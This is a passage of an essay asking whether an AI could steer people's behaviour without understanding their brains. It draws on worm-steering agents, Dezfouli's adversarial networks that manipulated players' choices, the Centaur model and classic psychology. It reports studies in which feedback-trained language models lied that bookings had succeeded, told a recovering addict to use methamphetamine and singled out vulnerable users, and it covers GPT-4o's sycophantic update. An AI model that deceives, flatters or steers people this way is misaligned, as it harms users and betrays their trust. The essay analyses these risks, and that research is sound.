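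A model of this kind predicts what each action would lead to, including actions the agent never takes, so it would fill in all nine cells of the bedtime table. But the result applies only to goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The babysitter with her card is roughly in that position.

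So a system that could get people to do any of a thousand things, through long chains of steps, would need to have learned a lot about how people respond. Sceptics about AI control can take some comfort from this. Richens and colleagues infer that no agent can reliably achieve a wide range of goals in a domain whose workings it cannot learn. If people turned out to be unpredictable beyond a few steps, nobody could reliably steer them through longer sequences.

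None of this requires a model of neurons. The states in the theorem are whatever the agent observes and its goals refer to. If the goals concern what a person says, buys or signs, the model has to predict those actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also allows models at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. Nobody has to write the model down or know that it exists, since Richens and colleagues recover it from behaviour without looking inside the agent.

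A defender of premise 2 could object that the theorem assumes a fully visible world, while people have moods and memories that nobody else can see. This is a real gap, and Richens and colleagues admit that they do not know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case. Yet even if a controller has to infer what it can't see, it may need facts such as whether someone is frightened or owes money, which people often infer about each other without brain scanners.

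### Anaesthetics, lithium and parasites

The theorems allow control without mechanistic understanding, and medicine has practised such control since William Morton's success with ether in 1846. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* traces the search for an explanation from the lipid theory of around 1900, which linked anaesthesia to the fatty parts of cells, to more recent work on ion channels in nerve cells. It is still unclear which molecular targets matter most. Meanwhile, more than 300 million patients a year receive a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*.

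The dispute extends to the most familiar drugs. Researchers often call propofol "GABAergic" because it enhances a GABA receptor that quietens neurons. *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* (Kale, Goldstein and Pandit, 2026) reviews 310 laboratory studies and reports that propofol reaches half its maximum effect on the most common form of this receptor at a concentration of 5.44 micromolar. It reaches half its maximum effect at lower concentrations on one type of nicotinic receptor (3.13 micromolar) and on a channel called HCN1 (4.19 micromolar). Most other anaesthetics also act on many targets at similar concentrations, though ketamine and a few others are more selective. Kale and colleagues argue that each drug works through its own spectrum of targets. Measurements on isolated receptors can't show which targets matter in a patient, but mice without the HCN1 gene need a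 47 per cent higher dose to lose consciousness, which suggests that HCN1 contributes and that other targets do too.

Anaesthetists can put patients to sleep without settling any of this. They know roughly how much of each drug stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts, and they adjust the dose for each patient. This knowledge is a *behavioural model*, one that predicts what people do from their situation and history without describing their neurons. Anaesthetists also use feedback, watching the patient and giving more if the dose is too low. Conant and Ashby thought feedback a primitive method, because something has to go wrong before the regulator can correct it. A cow that relied on feedback alone would start making heat only after its blood had cooled, but a real cow reacts as soon as its skin feels the cold. They were right about the delay, but a controller that can correct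 small errors quickly can manage with much poorer predictions.

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, suggests that people can find something that works without a correct theory. Some 75 years ago, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade gave lithium to about a dozen manic patients because of ideas about uric acid that Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, describes as completely false. Cade had also seen lithium injections make rodents quieter, but Belmaker points out that such injections cause painful ulcers, which would keep any animal still. Cade later banned the drug from his hospital. Cardiologists then recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and many of them died of poisoning. Lithium became usable when the Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou found, first in dogs, that it was safe if doctors measured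 its level in the blood and kept it within a range established by trial.

Researchers still do not fully know how lithium works, as Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025) acknowledge in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* attributes its effects to several processes inside cells rather than to any single receptor. But lithium is much weaker evidence than anaesthesia, because a psychiatrist who prescribes it influences a patient's mood without controlling it. In one large trial, BALANCE, 41 per cent of patients on lithium stayed free of episodes, against 31 per cent on the epilepsy drug valproate, and nothing about the patients predicted who would respond.

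Some parasites control their hosts' behaviour without understanding it. An *Ophiocordyceps* fungus makes an infected carpenter ant leave its nest, climb a plant and clamp its jaws on a leaf or twig. The ant dies there, and a stalk grows out of its head and scatters spores. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which can reproduce sexually only in cats, makes infected rats and mice less afraid of the smell of cats, although the size of the effect varies between studies. Neither parasite has a brain or a theory of its host's brain. Fungi whose chemicals happened to change an ant's behaviour in ways that helped the fungus spread left more offspring, and natural selection repeated this over millions of years. This process is a form of *black-box optimisation*, which means trying inputs and keeping what works without knowing why.

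In Virgo and colleagues' sense of the word, an observer could probably say that natural selection has put a model of the ant into the fungus. But the fungus has inherited something much closer to the babysitter's card than to the full table, since it carries out one programme and has no means of predicting what another chemical would do.

### Steering worms with light

In *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan (2024) needed five hours of recordings to train software that could steer a living *C. elegans* worm through its nervous system, even though nobody can yet fully simulate the worm.

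The team worked with six lines of worm, each genetically modified so that blue light activated certain neurons or green light silenced them. A single worm, about a millimetre long, crawled in an arena four centimetres wide under a camera and a lamp. A reinforcement learning agent, which is software that learns which actions earn the most reward, had to bring the worm to a target.

Three times a second, a program extracted the worm's position relative to the target, the angle of its body and the angle of its head. With the angles written as sines and cosines, this made six numbers per frame, and the agent received 90 numbers covering the last five seconds. It received no recordings from neurons and no wiring diagram, and it could only turn the lamp on or off.

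The researchers recorded worms for 20 minutes each while the lamp flashed at random, with a one-in-ten chance of coming on each second. They then trained the agents on these recordings, shifting and rotating the tracks to create more training data. The reward was the distance the worm moved towards the target in the five seconds after each decision, with a fixed reward for being at the target. Single agents were unstable, so the team combined 20 of them, or 30 for the more difficult lines, and turned the lamp on when the agents' average vote favoured it.

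In five of the six lines, worms with an agent got closer to the target than worms without one or worms under random flashes, with ten worms in each group. In the first line, where light activates a type of neuron involved in following chemical trails, scientists had already worked out a good strategy by hand. The agents did as well as that strategy, coming within 2.8 millimetres of the target on average. Nobody had a strategy for the other lines. In one of them, green light silenced the whole nervous system and froze the worms, but the agents used the burst of movement that followed. The agents failed in the sixth line, where the light acted on motor neurons along the worm's body.

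The agents learned to control the worms before the researchers understood what the agents had learned. The researchers worked this out afterwards by feeding the agents simulated postures and plotting when they would switch on the lamp. In the first line of worms, the decision depended mainly on whether the worm's head pointed towards the target. Controlling the worms also gave biologists hypotheses about what the neurons do.

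Li and colleagues also tested the three best lines in conditions that were not in the training data. They scattered pieces of paper between the worm and a patch of food. The agents had the food as their target but no information about the paper. Within 20 minutes, 11 of 20 worms from the first line reached the food with an agent, compared with none of 20 without one. In the second line the figures were 13 and 2. In the third, the agents helped only 2 of 20 worms reach the food, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. The worms could feel the paper, and this accounts for much of their success in getting round it.

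Moving an agent from one line to another was less successful. Worms from the second line tended to move away from the target when steered by agents trained on the first. This is not surprising, since light mostly makes worms from the first line go forwards and worms from the second reverse. However, agents trained on the second line worked better on the third line than the third line's own agents did.

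### How far narrow control goes

Defenders of the prerequisite claim can reasonably reply that the control in all these examples is narrow and fails in new conditions, and that only someone who knows how a system works could get it to do whatever they liked.

The reply is right that anaesthesia gives only narrow control, as a drugged drink does, but wrong that this control is fragile. The same few drugs work on people of every language, temperament and opinion, including people who try to stay awake. When a patient responds unusually, the anaesthetist can see it and change the dose.

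More than half the patients in BALANCE relapsed under ordinary conditions, so a defender of the view that control requires a model can point to lithium's failures without appealing to new conditions. A better theory of the illness might let doctors predict who will respond, but that would show only that knowledge of the brain is helpful, not that it is necessary.

The fungus fits the reply best. It produces one behavior in its host. In laboratory infections, an *Ophiocordyceps* species killed ants of species it does not naturally infect, but did not make them bite. Natural selection can adapt such a parasite to a new host, but only over many generations.

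The worm agents fit it less well. Their control was narrow, since they could only move a worm from place to place, but they could choose the place, and in two lines they coped with obstacles they had not encountered before. They failed when the researchers swapped the lines, but fixing this took only another five hours of recordings and the same training method, with no new theory of the worm. A controller that can relearn this quickly does not need knowledge that carries over from one animal to the next.

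Two further facts count in the defender's favour. When the agents' target lay half a centimetre from food, most worms from the two best lines left the target and went to eat. Harvard MCB's *AI Agents Help Worms Find Food by Integrating with Their Nervous Systems* explains that the worms could override the agents' signals if they had enough reason to. The experiment also depended on a lot of biology. Somebody had to put light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons, and Li and colleagues selected lines that responded to light and used measurements that biologists already knew to be relevant. But this knowledge of where to intervene and what to measure fell far short of a complete account of the worm's nervous system, and influence through language doesn't require modifying neurons in this way.

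Premise 1 is therefore true of broad control but mostly trivial for narrow control. A card, a dosing chart or an inherited chemical can be enough to get one result out of a system, and calling these models makes the premise true by definition. A controller that must reach many goals over many steps does need to predict how the system will respond, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues is good evidence for that. But its model can be implicit, approximate and only about behaviour. An AI would need to predict what people do to control them broadly, and it could try to learn this from the enormous record of what they have already done.

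## Learning to steer people from their behaviour alone

According to premise 2, a model good enough to control people has to describe the brain, because the brain produces their behaviour. One way to test this is to give a computer only records of people's behaviour and see whether it can steer them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran this test with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

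### An imitation to practise on

For each game, Dezfouli and colleagues used records of people playing under ordinary conditions to train a recurrent neural network, a type of network that keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. The network had to predict each player's next move from earlier moves, the rewards those moves had earned and what was on the screen. These networks were tiny, with between three and ten units each.

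The researchers then trained a second network to steer the imitation. This network decided which moves would earn a reward, or what would appear on the screen, and scored points whenever the imitation did what the researchers had chosen. It learned by trial and error and needed far more practice than human players could have provided. For the first game, the researchers tried 18 training set-ups, each for up to 900,000 steps.

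Finally, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played against the steering network. In two of the games, the imitation network processed each person's moves and gave the steering network an up-to-date summary of that player.

In the first game, the player chose between a left and a right square 100 times. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it had earned nothing. The steering network had to make players prefer one square, the target, but it could not do this by paying more for it, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It also had to commit to any reward before the player chose. It learned to place the target's rewards on turns when the player was likely to choose the target, and to use up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was likely to miss them. For example, some simulated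 players would try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target, so the network placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

The second game tests self-restraint. Players press the space bar when they see one shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see another, such as a blue triangle. Nine turns in ten call for a press, so pressing becomes a habit. The steering network could change only the order of the shapes over 350 turns, and it received no information about the individual player. It spread the rare shapes through the session but put more of them near the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. Crowding them all into the last few minutes would probably have made players more cautious.

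The third game is about trust and has ten rounds. In each, the player receives 20 units and can invest some of them with a trustee, played by the steering network. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to send back. One version of the network, trained to make as much money as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, tended to return about a third of the tripled amount when the investment was medium-sized. For example, if a player invests 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and sending back 10 leaves both with 20.

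| Game | People imitated | People steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per player, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust | 232 | 209 for profit, 155 for equality | The profit version earned more than a random trustee; the equality version left a smaller gap in earnings |

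A network with three units does not describe the brain, so these results count directly against premise 2. They also suggest that data about people can be more useful than a plausible theory of them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another steering network for the first game on simulated players that followed Q-learning, a standard rule in which a learner estimates each option's value and updates the estimate after every reward. This network got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but got the imitation of human players to choose it only 58.1 per cent of the time. The network trained on human play reached 76.4 per cent with the same imitation.

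Small networks can predict people in other games too. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2020) used networks with two layers of five units to predict moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Across 8,257 sequences of play, the networks' mean squared error was 0.12, against 0.18 for a standard statistical method. An older model built for this game scored 0.75, which is suspiciously bad, because giving both options a 50 per cent chance every time would score 0.25 on the usual scale for a yes-or-no choice.

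The control in these experiments was still slight. Little money was at stake. Players received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiley face in the first game or for each unit earned in the trust game, where investing nothing would have earned them $2. They had few possible moves, and the computer decided nearly everything else that happened. In the second game, steering added only about two errors in 350 turns, and the researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more. The 70 per cent in the first game is an average, six points lower than the score against the imitation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose play they imitated. They also warn that a model fitted to ordinary play can go wrong when steering pushes people into situations that did not arise in that play.

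The method could be adapted to different goals. In the trust game, the researchers used the same imitation of human players to train one trustee that exploited people and another that treated them fairly. They only had to change what the steering network was rewarded for.

### Centaur

Each of these games needed its own model to imitate the players. Broad control would require a model that predicts what people do across many situations. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents the most ambitious attempt so far, a model called Centaur.

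The team started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They turned 160 psychology experiments into plain text. A typical transcript describes a choice between two slot machines, then lists each key the participant pressed and how many points it won. The collection, called Psych-101, covers more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. The team trained Llama to predict only the key presses. This took about five days on a single processor and increased the number of parameters by 0.15 per cent.

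Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave the actual choice about 64 per cent and the specialised models about 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared, but its predictions of what a given person would do next were still far from certain.

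Centaur also worked on some tasks that differed from its training data. It predicted choices in a game about magic carpets after training on a version about spaceships, and in a game with three slot machines after training on games with two machines or more than three. It did better than plain Llama on questions from a law school admission test, although the team had excluded logical reasoning from the training data.

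Many cognitive scientists were unimpressed by Centaur. Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that, according to the critics, it recalls far more digits than people can and responds at superhuman speed. Their paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that successful prediction does not amount to explanation, which is the goal of cognitive science.

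Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, explain why prediction may tell us so little. A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Centaur rules out almost nothing, because it has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. If people's memories did improve with time, it could learn to predict that just as well. Orr and colleagues therefore call it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

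This criticism of Centaur's claim to explain the mind seems right. But using it to defend premise 2 would undermine the premise, because under premise 2 a controller cannot rely on a model that captures behaviour without cognition. Someone who wants to sell insurance does not need to know why people buy it, as long as the predictions are good.

A defender of premise 2 might reply that Centaur has come to describe the brain without anyone intending it. Binz and colleagues found that its internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people playing one of the games better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues call the claim of alignment with the brain "serious overreach", because nobody has worked out which parts of the model would correspond to which parts of the brain. Even if the alignment is real, training on behaviour was enough to produce it, so the controller still needs no neuroscience.

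Two other criticisms matter more for steering. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text of the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed the text would have predicted J throughout, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of past key presses, Centaur still predicted better than those models on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, which might include people's habit of repeating or alternating their choices. Centaur did make some use of the text, since it predicted better with the original wording than with any of the altered versions.

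Habits help predict what people will do if nobody interferes, but steering requires predicting what they will do when somebody changes the message. A model that gives too little weight to the instructions may do this poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues had less trouble because their data showed people responding to variation. For the trust game, they recorded players whose trustee repaid them at random, much as the researchers who steered worms first flashed the lamp at random.

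The other difficulty is that Centaur makes most of its predictions one step at a time, using the person's real history. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) points out that a rule as simple as "people repeat their last choice" can get most predictions right without ever producing a switch. When Centaur generated whole sequences of choices by itself, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. Binz and colleagues had run similar tests and reported a much closer match; in one game, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, and people earned 52.8. The results may differ because the two groups used different tasks and measures. The disagreement matters because a steering network that practised on Centaur would face the sequences Centaur generates, without a person's real choices to correct them.

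Binz and colleagues predicted choices but did not try to change them, so Centaur is weaker evidence against premise 2 than the three games are. It does show how prediction can come before understanding and help produce it. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the choices better than the three in the original study but worse than Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and noticed that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies, which fitted as well as Centaur.

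*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used AI agents to build theories from fifty experiments in which Centaur stood in for the participants, then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. It concludes that theories made this way can generalise to humans.

### What a theory saves

Trial and error can also work directly on people, without an imitation. Suppose a newsletter has two messages inviting readers to sign up. One persuades 5 per cent of readers and the other 6 per cent, but the editor does not know this. She sends each message to a random group and keeps whichever does better. This is black-box optimisation, and she needs only enough readers to tell a real difference from luck.

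The usual standard is a two-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power. If the messages were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty, and if they differ by as much as these two do, it will notice four times in five. The number of readers needed for each message is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

The first bracket depends on the standard of proof, the second on the random variation in sign-ups, and the denominator on the size of the difference. The formula has no term for people's reasons for signing up.

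Now suppose the editor has 1,000 candidate messages to compare with her current one. At 8,150 readers per message, she needs about 8 million readers. If a theory narrows the candidates to ten, she needs about 80,000, which is 99 per cent fewer. The theory need not involve neurons, and "readers respond to deadlines" would be enough if it were true.

This arithmetic simplifies several things. With 1,000 tests, about 25 useless messages would appear to beat the current one by luck. To keep the chance of even one false winner to about 5 per cent, she would need around 25,000 readers for each of 1,000 messages, or 14,000 for each of ten, which makes the theory even more valuable. But she could drop obvious failures early, which might save most of the 8 million readers. The number of readers needed also depends heavily on the size of the difference. Telling 5 per cent from 10 takes only about 430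 readers per message, while telling 5 from 5.5 takes more than 31,000. The calculation leaves out the readers who see the current message. It also assumes that readers respond independently, that their tastes stay the same during the test, and that the theory is right. If the theory is wrong, she could discard the best message along with 989 others, and she would not find it by testing the remaining ten.

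So data can make up for a lack of understanding, but someone who understands how people decide needs less of it. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) give some experimental support for the second point. They modelled how AI advice changes people's predictions about who has diabetes, assuming that advice alters the weight people give to each piece of information. Their model predicted decisions better than the alternatives they tried, and it remained accurate when trained on little data.

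How much a lack of theory protects people depends on who is trying to influence them. A platform with a billion users can find 8 million readers in a morning. A fraudster who wants one particular guard to open a door cannot make 8,150 attempts on him, and so needs to know something about guards, or about this guard, before the first conversation. A model that imitates people's behaviour can get around this limit by replacing real people during practice. Dezfouli and colleagues built such a model from records of 484 people, and their steering network practised on it for hundreds of thousands of steps before they tried it on anyone.

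### Influence that nobody asked for

In all these cases, somebody chose the behaviour in advance. Language models can be trained to influence people in the same deliberate way. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a small model whenever another model, playing the listener, moved closer to a chosen opinion. The small model became much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other simulated listeners. But the listeners were all software. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the simulated changes of mind looked reasonable. (Other researchers have post-trained models for political persuasion and measured the effect on real people.)

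Training can also produce influence that no designer wanted. Companies often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly, in the hope that people will favour true and useful ones. But flattery and reassuring lies also earn high ratings, and the training method cannot distinguish them from true and useful answers.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users who wanted help with bookings, emotional support or advice. When a booking failed, the trained model would sometimes claim that it had succeeded. In one conversation, it told a recovering addict to take a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the working week. In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward such behaviour. The model learned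 to recognise these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while treating the others properly. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

The models were small by today's standards and the victims were simulated, so the study is best read as an early warning. Training that rewarded approval was enough for the models to find vulnerable people, even though nobody had given them a theory of such people or told them to look for any.

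On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. The company's own diagnosis does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

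The GPT-4o episode produced no measurement of whether a model that people liked also changed what they did, but later research examined this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains on ratings would therefore reward answers that have these effects, even if no one there knew about them.

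Participants reported what they intended to do, but the experiments did not check whether they later apologised. This kind of flattery also does not amount to control, even in the more serious cases where people have linked chatbot use to delusions, because nobody chose the outcome. However, the training method does not depend on what the reward measures. A designer who replaced ratings with purchases, donations or time spent talking would use the same trial and error to pursue a chosen behaviour, and would need a great many users but no understanding of their brains.

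## What psychology and behavioural science contribute

The networks that steered people through simple games used no theory of why people behave as they do. Psychologists have such theories, and most of them don't refer to neurons. If some of these theories are good enough to steer people with, premise 2 is false, and anyone who wants to control people can start by trying what the theories suggest.

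### Skinner's three links

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner made the boldest case for leaving out the brain. Skinner (1953), in *Why Organisms Behave*, a chapter of his book *Science and Human Behavior*, traced the act of drinking a glass of water through three links. Something happens to a person from outside, such as hours without water. This produces an inner condition, thirst, which in turn produces the drinking. If E is the outside event, I the inner condition and B the behaviour, then

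I = f(E) and B = g(I), so B = g(f(E))

Someone who has measured how likely people are to drink after a given number of hours without water knows the combined function and can use it without knowing *f* or *g*.

Skinner accepted that behaviour has inner causes. He expected neuroscientists to describe one day the exact events that precede the words "No, thank you", but he doubted that anyone would have this information in time to predict a particular refusal. Nor could anyone in 1953 directly set the state of a person's neurons. To make a man thirsty, one has to withhold water, salt his food or heat the room, all of which are outside causes. Skinner conceded that direct knowledge of the inner condition would let an observer predict drinking without knowing the person's history, and that a technique for acting on that condition would increase control. He therefore thought knowledge of the brain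 could be helpful but was not necessary for predicting and controlling behaviour.

Skinner's best evidence came from reinforcement, which means following an act with a consequence that makes the act more likely in future. He found that the *schedule*, the rule for which acts earn a reward, strongly affects how an animal behaves.

| Schedule | Rule | What pigeons do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A peck pays once a set time has passed, such as five minutes | Peck slowly after each reward, then speed up |
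| Variable interval | The same, but the time varies around an average | Peck steadily for hours |
| Fixed ratio | Every fiftieth peck pays, for example | Peck in fast runs, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | The number of pecks varies around an average | Peck very fast, with no regular pauses |

Some pigeons on a variable-interval schedule, in which food became available every five minutes on average, pecked two or three times a second for up to fifteen hours. They could have earned only about 180 rewards in that time, so they pecked 600 to 900 times for each one. Pecking faster on an interval schedule brings hardly any more food. On a ratio schedule, where food depends on the number of pecks, a bird that pecks twice as fast gets food twice as often. If the ratio varies, the next peck is always as likely to bring food as any other. Skinner's pigeons kept up five pecks a second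 for many hours on variable-ratio schedules.

Slot machines also pay on a variable ratio. Skinner suggested that their owners would do better with a machine that paid at varying intervals, but only while the gambler was playing exceptionally fast. He worked this out from the behaviour of pigeons, without referring to pigeon or human brains.

This control is real but narrow. The experimenter decides when a hungry bird eats and tries only to change how often it performs one act. People have other sources of reward, which makes the predictions less reliable. Weekly wages resemble a fixed-interval schedule, so they ought to make people slack off after payday. Skinner acknowledged that they don't, and attributed this to employers also docking pay for absence and sending supervisors round. His explanation is plausible, but he added it after the simple prediction had failed.

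### Chomsky's objections

Skinner's formula implies that some function connects outside events to behaviour, but not that the function is simple or that anyone can find it. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point central to his attack on Skinner's later book about language. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) argued that Skinner's terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory, though he did not dispute the pigeon experiments.

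Skinner held that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky replied that the person might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, was hanging too low, or reminded them of last summer's camping trip. Skinner could trace each remark to a different property of the picture, but only after hearing it, so his explanation could not predict what the person would say.

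Chomsky made a similar objection to "reinforcement". In the laboratory the word means a food pellet, but in Skinner's account of language an author can be reinforced by readers who live centuries later, and a child reinforces himself by imitating an aeroplane. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of saying that X wants or likes Y. He also cited evidence that animals learn without any obvious reward. Once food appeared in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food made far fewer errors than rats new to it. Children also pick up words from television and from other children in the street.

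These objections are strong and seem to have been right about speech, but they do not successfully defend premise 2. Chomsky thought that predicting a complex organism's behaviour would normally require knowledge of its internal structure, by which he meant how it processes information and organises its behaviour. He wrote that researchers without independent evidence from neurophysiology have to infer that structure from behaviour and outside events. A network trained only on people's choices, such as Centaur, may capture some of that structure in this way.

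Chomsky also rejected Skinner's claim to offer practical control of speech, arguing that nobody can control which property of an object a person will respond to, "except in highly artificial cases". Casinos and phone apps are such cases, because their designers decide what the user sees and what earns a reward.

### The intentional stance

Chomsky complained that Skinner's technical vocabulary concealed ordinary words such as "want". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), argued that such words are an excellent tool for prediction. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the object's exact state. The *design stance* relies on the assumption that the object will work as designed, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The *intentional stance* involves treating the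 object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett imagined a contest between a person and a Martian who can predict the movement of every particle but has no concept of belief. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and the person's success looks like magic to it.

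This counts against premise 2 more directly than the pigeon example does, since people use the method on each other all the time. It also suggests that a manipulator might target beliefs rather than desires. A fraudster can't easily change a woman's wish to keep her savings safe, but he can tell her that her account has been compromised and that the money would be safer in another one. If she believes him, her wish to protect her savings will lead her to move them.

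The intentional stance has limits, and Dennett admitted some of them. It can predict which side a politician will take but not the exact words of her speech. It depends on people being roughly rational and on the observer knowing what they want. It also can't predict how large an effect will be. A campaign manager can use it to predict that voters who fear burglary will like a promise of more police, but needs experiments to find out whether the promise will move one voter in five or one in five hundred.

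### What four famous findings amount to

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a person who got a treatment will score higher than one who did not 56 per cent of the time at a *d* of 0.2, and 71 per cent of the time at 0.8. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent, so even a large effect leaves a lot of uncertainty about individuals.

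Findings on conformity have replicated best. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) combined 125 experiments of this type and found an average effect size of 0.89. *The Power of Social Influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with Swiss students and again found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. But two answers in three were still right, and in Asch's work a single dissenting ally removed most of the pressure to conform.

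Obedience varies much more with the situation. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of the 40 participants obeyed instructions to give what they thought were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum. It traced the differences between versions to factors such as how close the victim was, how far away the experimenter was and whether other people refused. Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009 stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70 per cent of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's. Someone who controls the situation can therefore get many strangers to obey, but cannot tell in advance which of them will refuse.

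People are more likely to agree to a large request if they have first agreed to a small one, but the effect now looks much weaker than it did in the original experiment. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawns. Of those asked outright, only 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign. In later meta-analyses, the average correlation between the small request and agreement to the large one was about 0.16, roughly the difference between 42 and 58 per cent agreeing. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

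*Repetition* makes claims seem truer. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010) and found effect sizes of about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the comparison. Knowing the right answer does not reliably protect people. Most of this work, though, measured how true people rated trivia, such as the length of a river. A slightly higher rating does not show that a person would vote differently or hand over money.

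### The dispute over nudges

A nudge changes how choices are presented without forbidding any option or altering financial incentives much. An employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, or a city might send householders a postcard about building repairs. Governments have set up more than 200 units to apply these ideas.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43. They also found moderate publication bias, which this average did not correct for. Researchers tend to write up successful experiments, and journals tend to accept them, while failures often go unpublished. The same bias affects older research on persuasion.

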